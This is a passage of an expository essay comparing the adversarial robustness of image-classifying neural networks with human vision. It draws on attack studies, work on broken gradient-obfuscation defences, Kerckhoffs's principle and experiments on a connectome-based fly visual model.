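In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked ordinary and robustified networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 4/255, or 1.6%. The table gives the share of photographs on which each kind of attack changed the network's answer. Swin-L, a large transformer, was one of the most robust networks they tested.

| What the attacker gets | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robustified ResNet-50 | Robustified Swin-L |
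|---|---|---|---|
| The full gradient | at least 90% | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Confidences, 1,000 queries | over 40% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| Only the final label, 1,000 queries | under 40% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| No queries, images from an ordinary surrogate | up to 90% | under 3% | about 1% |

The "at least 90%" is a minimum because an attacker who has the gradient could also use the surrogate's images.

The label-only attack is the closest to what an experimenter could do in an hour with a human volunteer, except that the networks answered consistently. The robustified ResNet-50 looks almost immune to this attack, but an attacker with access to its gradient succeeds ten times as often. If an experimenter attacked ten photographs using only labels, which would take more than eight hours with a volunteer, the chance of failing on all ten would be about 64%. With the gradient, the experimenter would succeed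 on about four of them. Even against the ordinary network, the label-only attack failed on most photographs.

That attack, SignFlip, dates from 2020, and newer ones are better. The 2026 attack of Liu and colleagues fooled a robustified network on about half of photographs within 1,000 queries, but with a budget three times as large. More queries don't necessarily help much. Djilani and colleagues also tried TREMBA, an attack that learns from surrogates and then searches with about 4,000 queries. Quadrupling the queries raised its success rate on the robustified ResNet-50 only from 3.6% to 5.2%.

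Limited access also makes differences between networks harder to detect. Attackers who could use the gradient succeeded on 50.5% of photographs against a small robustified network, ResNet-18, and on 42.9% against a much larger one, WideResNet-50. Attackers who saw only labels succeeded on 4.6% and 3.8%. To detect a difference that small between two human observers, an experimenter would have to attack almost 10,000 photographs per person, at 50 minutes per photograph.

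### Defences that hid their gradients

Engineers have often concluded that a network was robust because an attack on it failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven made the gradient missing, random or useless but did little to make the network less fragile. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets the designers set.

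One of these defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attackers ran the network with the real encoding but computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of it. Their attack reduced the network's accuracy on small photographs to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' attack.

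Another defence resized each image at random and padded it with a random border. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought it would be computationally impossible for an attack to cover many more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices and reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the network in all ten trials. Averaging ten gradients at each step was enough to defeat another defence, which switched off neurons at random.

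People share some of the features that made these defences look good, since their answers are partly random and nobody can compute a gradient for them. Athalye and colleagues also write that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially", for example to a few thousand steps. Anyone attacking a person is limited to about that many steps, which hinders the attack but doesn't make the person less fragile.

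This history is a good reason to distrust restricted tests, but it doesn't show that human robustness is the same kind of illusion. Engineers built those defences to pass a particular test, and the conference accepted ones that had passed it. Human vision went through no comparable selection for hidden gradients. Two of the nine defences held up, and both relied on training with adversarial examples.

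Another sign of a hidden gradient is that images made on other networks often work better against the defence than attacks that use its own gradient. One version of the thermometer network kept 80% accuracy under its designers' gradient attack, but only 67% on images that they had made with a different network. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual checks miss some cases, so this sign isn't fully reliable. But it is one of the few that researchers can look for in people, because making images on another network requires no access to the target.

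### Images that need no queries

If people were ordinary networks with hidden gradients, adversarial images made on other ordinary networks should fool them, as they fool undefended networks. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) combined 24 public networks with 11 attack methods to make 264 transfer attacks. The best of these reduced an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy from 80.4% to zero. The attacker needed no query-based search, though this assumes the attacker knows which of the 264 attacks will work best.

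People barely react to images like these. In Veerabadran and colleagues' test with the smallest changes, people chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for an unseen network. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had very little effect on viewers. The lack of queries and gradients can't fully explain this resistance, because the attacks on networks didn't query the target or use its gradient either.

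A defender of the access explanation can reply that networks are close surrogates for one another, and that no equally close surrogate for a person exists. Similarity does affect transfer. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarial images made on an ordinary network transferred especially well to similar networks, such as from a small DenseNet to a large one. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which tested networks for medical images, transfer attacks succeeded 91 to 93% of the time between transformers and 72 to 82% between convolutional networks, where the rate depended on which network was the surrogate.

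Yet ordinary networks remain vulnerable to adversarial images made on quite different networks. Awad and colleagues used four small ordinary networks, three convolutional and one transformer, to make images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Eight larger ordinary networks from a range of families averaged 32.9% accuracy on these images.

The effect of training data is less clear, because all of those networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. But the ImageNet surrogates of Xu and colleagues also helped attack CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, so attacks can transfer despite different training data. A person's visual experience differs from ImageNet much more than captioned pictures do, and nobody has measured how a difference that large affects transfer.

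### How close a surrogate has to be

A perturbation made on a surrogate can fool an ordinary network even when it aligns only slightly with that network's gradient. The Boundary Attack reached a wrong label on ResNet-50 at a median L2 norm of about 0.12, and a budget of 4/255 allows a norm of up to 6.1. If the decision boundary is flat, a perturbation that uses the whole budget needs a cosine of only 0.12/6.1, or 0.02, with the target's gradient. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.003. One of the simpler transfer attacks that Djilani and colleagues tried changed the ordinary ResNet-50's answer on 58% of photographs, which is roughly what a cosine of 0.02 would produce.

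If people's borders were as close to photographs as an ordinary network's, perturbations with a norm of 30 from an ordinary ResNet-50 could hardly affect viewers, as was found, only if their cosine with the viewers' gradients was below about 0.12/30, or 0.004. A cosine that small is barely better than a random guess, which seems unlikely for a kind of network whose features predict brain scans fairly well, although McNeal and Ratan Murty found that equally accurate brain-scan models can have almost unrelated gradients. The calculation is also rough, because real borders curve. Still, the most likely explanation is that people's borders are further from photographs than an ordinary network's, so a shortage of good surrogates probably isn't enough to defend the strongest version of the access explanation.

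It is hard to tell how robust people are from adversarial images made on ordinary networks, because most of these images fail against robustified networks too. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the transfer attacks of Djilani and colleagues changed an ordinary ResNet-50's answer on up to 99.7% of photographs, but a robustified ResNet-50's answer on at most 16%. The two networks had the same architecture and differed mainly in their training. An attacker with the full gradient can make the robustified network fail on 44% of photographs with a quarter of that budget. People who resist images made on ordinary networks may therefore be only as robust as a robustified ResNet-50, or much more robust.

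Attacks on robustified networks work better when the surrogate is robustified too. When Djilani and colleagues switched to a robustified surrogate, the success rate of one attack on Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. They also compared gradients and found that robustified networks were more closely aligned with each other than with ordinary ones, even across very different architectures and sizes. Gaziv and colleagues found that robustified surrogates also worked better against people, who resemble robustified networks in this way too.

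However, the resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because attacks made with robustified surrogates can also transfer better to ordinary targets. The next table gives the average accuracy of Awad and colleagues' targets under attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Robustified target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robustified | 26.6% | 13.2% |

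Awad and colleagues suggest that robust training makes different networks rely on the same features. In one example, a robustly trained network responded to the head, body and legs of an ostrich, while an ordinary one responded mostly to feather texture and patches of background.

Djilani and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary targets: robustified surrogates did worse against them by an average of 35 percentage points. Their budget was only a quarter as large. Awad and colleagues had also trained their surrogates to resist changes of only 2/255, and such mild robust training may produce perturbations that work against both kinds of target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, cautions that an attack's success on ordinary networks doesn't always predict its success on defended ones. The failure of ordinary surrogates is therefore better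 evidence about people than the success of robustified ones.

A network can also resist transferred images without being robust. Sitawarin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on adversarial images made with just three public networks, a method they call PubDef. The network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest of the 264 transfer attacks, compared with 36% for the best robustified network of the same architecture. But an attacker who follows a PubDef network's own gradient for enough steps can reduce its accuracy to 0%.

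PubDef is a contrived case, since nobody has trained people on adversarial images. But Elsayed and colleagues raised the possibility in 2018 that people are vulnerable to quite different patterns, and transfer attacks from ordinary networks can't rule that out.

### An experiment with matched access

A direct test would disguise networks as people and attack everyone in the same way:

1. Take an ordinary network and a robustified one, and measure how often an attacker with the full gradient can break each.
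2. Make both networks answer like a person. They return only a category, and they are noisy enough to give the same answer to a repeated borderline image about three times in four. Their criterion drifts, and recent images and answers influence the next response.
3. Attack each network with the best label-only method for noisy targets, using at most a few thousand queries per photograph and no resets. Allow surrogates, but only ones that predict the disguised network about as poorly as today's networks predict people.
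4. Attack people in exactly the same way.

The disguised networks are known to be fragile, so attacking them would show how robust a fragile system looks when attackers have only human-level access. That would provide a baseline for interpreting the human result.

Sitawarin and colleagues ran part of this experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used the Square attack with 1,000 queries, both with and without random noise (2% of the brightness range) on every image. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

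| Network | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% → 0.2% | 89.2% → 66.2% |
| Robustified | 85.3% → 67.3% | 85.0% → 78.9% |
| PubDef | 96.1% → 8.8% | 88.9% → 79.8% |

With noise, the ordinary network looked almost as robust as a robustified network without it. Adding noise to both shrank the gap between them under attack from 67 percentage points to 13. PubDef with noise did best, and even without noise it kept 88.6% accuracy under the best transfer attack. But an attacker who can use PubDef's gradient reduces its accuracy to zero when there is no noise, and could probably do the same with noise by averaging over it. A network can therefore do well on roughly the kinds of test that people have faced and still fail completely against an attacker who has its gradient.

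The attacker in this test saw the network's confidences, which is more information than a person could provide. But the Square attack keeps or rejects each change after a single comparison, so noise easily makes it keep bad changes or reject good ones.

PopSkipJump, an attack designed for noisy targets, does better. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) reports that 7% noise raises a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under this attack by almost 13%, but lowers its accuracy on clean images by almost 30%. Much of the protection in the table probably comes from the choice of attack.

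People's sensory noise may hinder an attacker more than noise added to every image would. Zimmer and colleagues propose adding noise only when the network's confidence is low, as it is near the border, where a label-only attack has to search. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, this raised accuracy under PopSkipJump by up to 20% and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 2%. People's sensory noise also matters mainly near the border.

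Neither team made the network's answers drift or depend on earlier queries, so their results don't show what the full disguise would do. But they give a rough idea of how much work testing volunteers would take. With noise, the Square attack overturned 26% of the ordinary network's correct answers and 7% of the robustified network's. To tell which of the two a volunteer resembled, an experimenter would need to attack around 30 photographs. At 1,000 answers per photograph, that is 25 hours of trials, and probably more if the volunteer gave only labels.

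## Is human robustness only security through obscurity?

Security through obscurity means that a system is safe only as long as attackers don't know how it works. Engineers use the term as a criticism, and defences that merely hid a network's gradient have repeatedly failed. The same criticism might apply to human robustness, because nobody knows in detail how a human brain recognizes a cat.

### From military ciphers to networks

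The rule against relying on obscurity dates from 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six conditions for a military field cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The best known is that the system must not require secrecy, so that it causes no trouble if the enemy captures it. By "system" he meant the tables, code books and machines that officers need to use the cipher, not the key, which the correspondents keep secret. The more officers carry this material, the more likely the enemy is to capture a set. He also wanted the key to be easy to remember without notes and easy to change.

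He had reason to worry. During the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered telegram reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked an officer to try reading it without the key, and the officer did so in a few hours.

Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, argues more generally that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have as few secrets as possible, and they should be easy to replace.

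Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, made the principle a rule for testing defences against adversarial examples. Testers should assume that the attacker knows everything about the network and its defence. The defender may keep a small secret, as cryptographers do, if the defender can replace it efficiently after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every query meet both conditions, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

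Researchers still test defences this way. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), the attacker knows the classifier and the design of the detector that protects it, but not one secret string of bits. The attacker treats the string as a random draw from many plausible ones and designs images accordingly. Assuming so much knowledge makes practical sense because, as *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) points out, the code of such detectors is often public, and attackers can infer the rest or steal it by breaking into a computer network.

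A few failed attacks also can't show that a system is robust, because robustness means that no attack works. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who deliberately searches for it might find it quickly.

### An untested brain

By this standard, nobody has shown that people are robust. If someone submitted a human brain as a defence, testers would object that no attacker had ever had full access to it. Correctly recognizing millions of objects is only something like passing the million random tests. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, add that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the attack that someone finds. If people have such a flaw, they are therefore already vulnerable, even if nobody has found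 an attack that exploits it.

Carlini and colleagues don't apply their own rule to people. They call the gap in robustness between people and machines "astonishingly large" and take it as a sign that the two make decisions in fundamentally different ways. But they compare networks under attack with people who are just looking at pictures. They also write that anyone studying this gap needs a sense of the maximum vulnerability, but researchers have a reasonable estimate of that only for the networks.

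The obvious reply is that Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule about what designers should assume, not evidence that a hidden weakness exists. A secret cipher may also be an excellent one. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-designed system can make it harder to attack, and they object mainly to relying on obscurity as the primary protection. Kerckhoffs's own reason for the principle doesn't apply to people either, because an intruder can't capture a brain's code book or copy its connections from a server.

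The principle's usual advice, to publish the design and invite attacks, doesn't fit people well either. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) reports, based on a game-theoretic model, that hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting scrutiny. In practice, much of the benefit of scrutiny comes from outsiders finding flaws that the designers then fix. Nobody can release a fix for the visual cortex, so publishing a human weakness might help attackers more than anyone else.

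Limits set by biology should also last longer than a secret. A secret can leak overnight, but faster computers won't make a volunteer answer in a thousandth of a second, or let an experimenter reset the volunteer afterwards. Kerckhoffs himself asked only that a cipher be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. Modern cryptographers assume that attackers have limited computing power but can think of any algorithm that would break the system. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) explores what happens if attackers' ingenuity is limited too, and whether a system could gain security by learning from the queries it receives. People do learn during an attack, though what they learn may not protect them.

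Kerckhoffs, however, objected to relying on delay. Some officers thought a cipher was good enough if it held for three or four hours, because battlefield orders soon go out of date. He replied that once the enemy has solved one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key. Similarly, however long it took to find an image that fools many people, anyone could then copy it and show it to millions. Slow answers also protect people only from attackers who have to search by asking them, not from transfer attacks.

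The principle therefore matters more for some purposes than others. Someone who relies on people to catch what a network misses should assume that people have weaknesses until a serious search has failed to find any. But a scientist trying to explain human vision can't assume either that people have these weaknesses or that they don't.

### Is every brain its own key?

If people's shared anatomy is the system, the connections that differ from person to person might be the key. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) proposes protecting networks this way. A company would build a different key into each version of its product, so adversarial images made for the mass-market version would fail on the industrial one. If people were protected the same way, an image that fooled one viewer would fail on others.

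Different people's brains respond differently to the same picture. When Gu and colleagues showed six people the same images, the correlation between two people's responses in a target region ranged from 0 to 0.35. Scan noise explained some of this disagreement, but a person's two responses to an image usually matched each other better than they matched anyone else's. Chen and colleagues, who designed images for the amygdala, also used models of eight people's brains to make images for six visual regions. For every region, the best images for one person resembled each other more than they resembled the best images for other people. But the images were ranked by the models' predicted responses, so this result describes the models and not measured brain responses.

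A brain is a poor secret key by the two conditions of Carlini and colleagues. Its owner can't replace it after a leak, and an attacker can learn a little about it by asking the owner questions, as Wei and colleagues showed with images of digits designed to make two particular people disagree.

More importantly, the attacker may not need the key. Suppose that each person's gradient has a part that everyone shares and an individual part unrelated to anyone else's. If the cosine between two people's gradients is c, the shared part has a cosine of √c with each of them. Where the border is flat, an attacker who knows only the shared part needs a perturbation 1/√c times as long as one tailored to the viewer:

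| Cosine between two people's gradients | Length of a perturbation for everyone, compared with a tailored one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 0.1 | 3.2 times |
| 0.01 | 10 times |

Individual differences therefore protect people well only if their gradients have almost nothing in common. Nobody has measured the cosine similarity between different people's gradients. Viewers' agreement on ambiguous images suggests that their gradients have a good deal in common, but McNeal and Ratan Murty's brain models show that similar responses don't guarantee similar gradients.

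Images that work on many people show that the shared part is large enough to use, at least for visible changes. Almost every experiment that has shifted people's answers with designed images used the same images for all viewers. In their amygdala experiment, Chen and colleagues averaged the models of eight people and started from 65 photographs whose predicted effect was near zero. The images designed to raise the amygdala's response did so in six new people, but no more than well-chosen photographs did. The images designed to lower it had no significant effect.

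There is much less evidence on tiny changes. The slight preference that Veerabadran and colleagues measured at 2/255 must be partly shared between people, because the images were made without any information about the viewers. Individual differences may well hide weaknesses unique to one person, but they do little to protect people from shared ones.

### Attacking a fly's wiring diagram

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a model of a visual system whose wiring is known. The model, FlyNet, simulates the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. It has 45,669 neurons of 65 types, and its 1.5 million connections come from a connectome, a synapse-by-synapse map of the tissue. The map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how strong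 each synapse is or how quickly each neuron reacts. FlyNet's designers therefore fitted 734 parameters by training the model to track motion in an animated film. They used no recordings from flies, yet the simulated neurons respond much as real ones do.

The attack targets the model's prediction of whether an approaching patterned ball or cube will hit or miss. The researchers trained a small separate network, the decoder, to make this prediction from the activity of 5,768 motion-sensitive neurons in FlyNet. They then followed the gradient back through the decoder, FlyNet and the simulated scene to the pattern on the object's surface, and changed the pattern until the model predicted a miss for an object on a collision course.

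This setup avoids a problem with the experiments on people. A heavily altered photograph of a cat may really look like a dog, but a ball that is about to hit the fly will hit it whatever pattern the ball has, so "miss" is always a mistake. The attackers could therefore make large changes. In one attack, the smallest changes that fooled the model on at least 80% of frames averaged about 13% of the brightness range. That is far more than the one percent in the crocodile conjecture, so the results are little evidence about changes that small.

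Garcia-Duran and colleagues compared FlyNet with two models that have the same neuron types but learned their detailed wiring in training. The table gives each model's accuracy, averaged over all the disturbance strengths tested.

| Disturbance | FlyNet, 1.5 million connections | Learned wiring, 1.5 million | Learned wiring, 7.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the object's pattern | 99% | 99% | 99% |
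| Optimized pattern, L-infinity budget | 57% | 68% | 66% |
| Optimized pattern, L2 budget | 38% | 62% | 54% |

FlyNet also averaged at least 87% under flicker, fog, shaking and other common kinds of video corruption, but it was not robust to optimized patterns. An attack that estimated the gradient from the model's outputs also worked. Someone who tested FlyNet only on common corruptions, which are roughly the bad images people see in daily life, would have thought it very robust.

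FlyNet was the least robust of the three models under every attack, so these results show no sign that a fly's wiring protects against adversarial examples. The comparison is imperfect, because the model with the same number of connections had about 1.5 million fitted parameters, compared with FlyNet's 734, and the researchers tested only one trained copy of each model.

#### One statistic is enough

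The strangeness of the optimized patterns can't alone explain the model's mistakes. For each pattern that fooled the model, the researchers looked for the nearest one that restored the right answer. These restored patterns were just as unlike the training patterns as the ones that fooled the model.

A better explanation comes from how flies detect motion. When an object approaches, its image expands, so a bright patch at one point appears a moment later at a neighbouring point further from the centre. A detector can pick this up by comparing the two points with a short delay τ, and subtracting the same comparison in the opposite direction:

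g = average of [inner(t − τ) × outer(t) − outer(t − τ) × inner(t)]

Here "inner" and "outer" are the brightness at the two points, relative to the average over the whole view. A positive g indicates expansion and a negative g indicates contraction. The patterns that fooled FlyNet reversed the sign of g, so an approaching object produced the signal of a shrinking one.

The researchers then optimized patterns without FlyNet, solely to minimize g, with a delay of 80 milliseconds. These patterns lowered the model's estimated probability of a hit to about 0.3. Patterns that maximized g left the probability above 0.8.

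This is close to the situation Kerckhoffs had in mind. The final attack relied on the general method by which flies detect motion, which biologists had worked out from insects decades earlier, and didn't use the strength of any synapse. An attacker who knows the system may therefore not need the key, which here is the synapse strengths. But the researchers chose this statistic while analysing attacks that did use the gradient, so the experiment shows that an attacker could manage without access once someone has identified the weakness.

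Real flies have a related weakness. In the reverse-phi illusion, a moving pattern swaps light and dark between frames, and the motion appears to reverse. Flies turn the wrong way in response, and the illusion also works on macaques and people. When Garcia-Duran and colleagues inverted the contrast of the approaching object every third of a second, FlyNet's estimated probability of a hit dropped at each switch and then recovered. Reverse-phi also reverses the sign of g, which links an illusion in living animals to an adversarial attack on a model of their brain.

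The neurons' activity is weaker evidence for the link. The fooling patterns moved the activity about 20% of the way towards the response to reverse-phi, but the harmless restored patterns also moved it 15%.

Wichmann and Geirhos treat visual illusions and adversarial examples as separate, but in FlyNet both exploited the same weakness in different ways. Some human illusions might also point to weaknesses that an attacker could exploit with less obvious pictures, although nobody has shown this for object recognition.

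#### What might not hold in a living fly

FlyNet's training didn't fully reproduce the fly. No single trained copy had the right preferences in all eight types of motion-detecting neuron, so the researchers combined parts of two copies. The decoder that judged hits and misses is a bigger uncertainty, because it stands in for the neurons a real fly uses to detect approaching objects and jump away, and those neurons might not be fooled by the same patterns. That decoder can't be the whole problem, though, since a separate one that estimated the object's position and speed also went wrong.

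Nobody has shown the optimized patterns to a fly. The experiment would be fairly simple, because flies jump away from approaching objects and the experimenter could count how often they fail to jump.

### What fuller access to a human brain would take

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly two million times as many as FlyNet. Even with a complete map of its connections, an attacker could not compute the gradient without first fitting the strengths of the synapses and the speeds of the neurons. Garcia-Duran and colleagues list other things that FlyNet leaves out, including the circuits that turn vision into action, chemicals that change how neurons respond, learning, random variation at synapses, and the spikes many neurons use to communicate. An attacker would need at least some of these to predict what a person will say they see.

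They expect to learn something from incomplete maps, though. Mammals also detect motion by correlating neighbouring points, so experimenters could use models built from larger connectomes to find new illusions to try on mammals. As in the fly, such a model would be most useful for finding weaknesses that a whole species shares.

An attacker targeting a particular person would also need data from that person. Chen and colleagues suggest that models trained on more scans from one person might allow more reliable control of that person's brain than models of an average brain. They also want to target single voxels or patterns across many voxels, but only after checking how well the model predicts each voxel.

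An attacker with more scans of a person's brain might still not know what that person perceives. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) reports that models of people's brains could be highly specific to each person but still not reflect which images that person found similar. Training the models on other people's judgements helped in general but didn't capture the individual. Training them on a small number of the person's own judgements did, so even an attacker with excellent scans would probably have to ask the person some questions.
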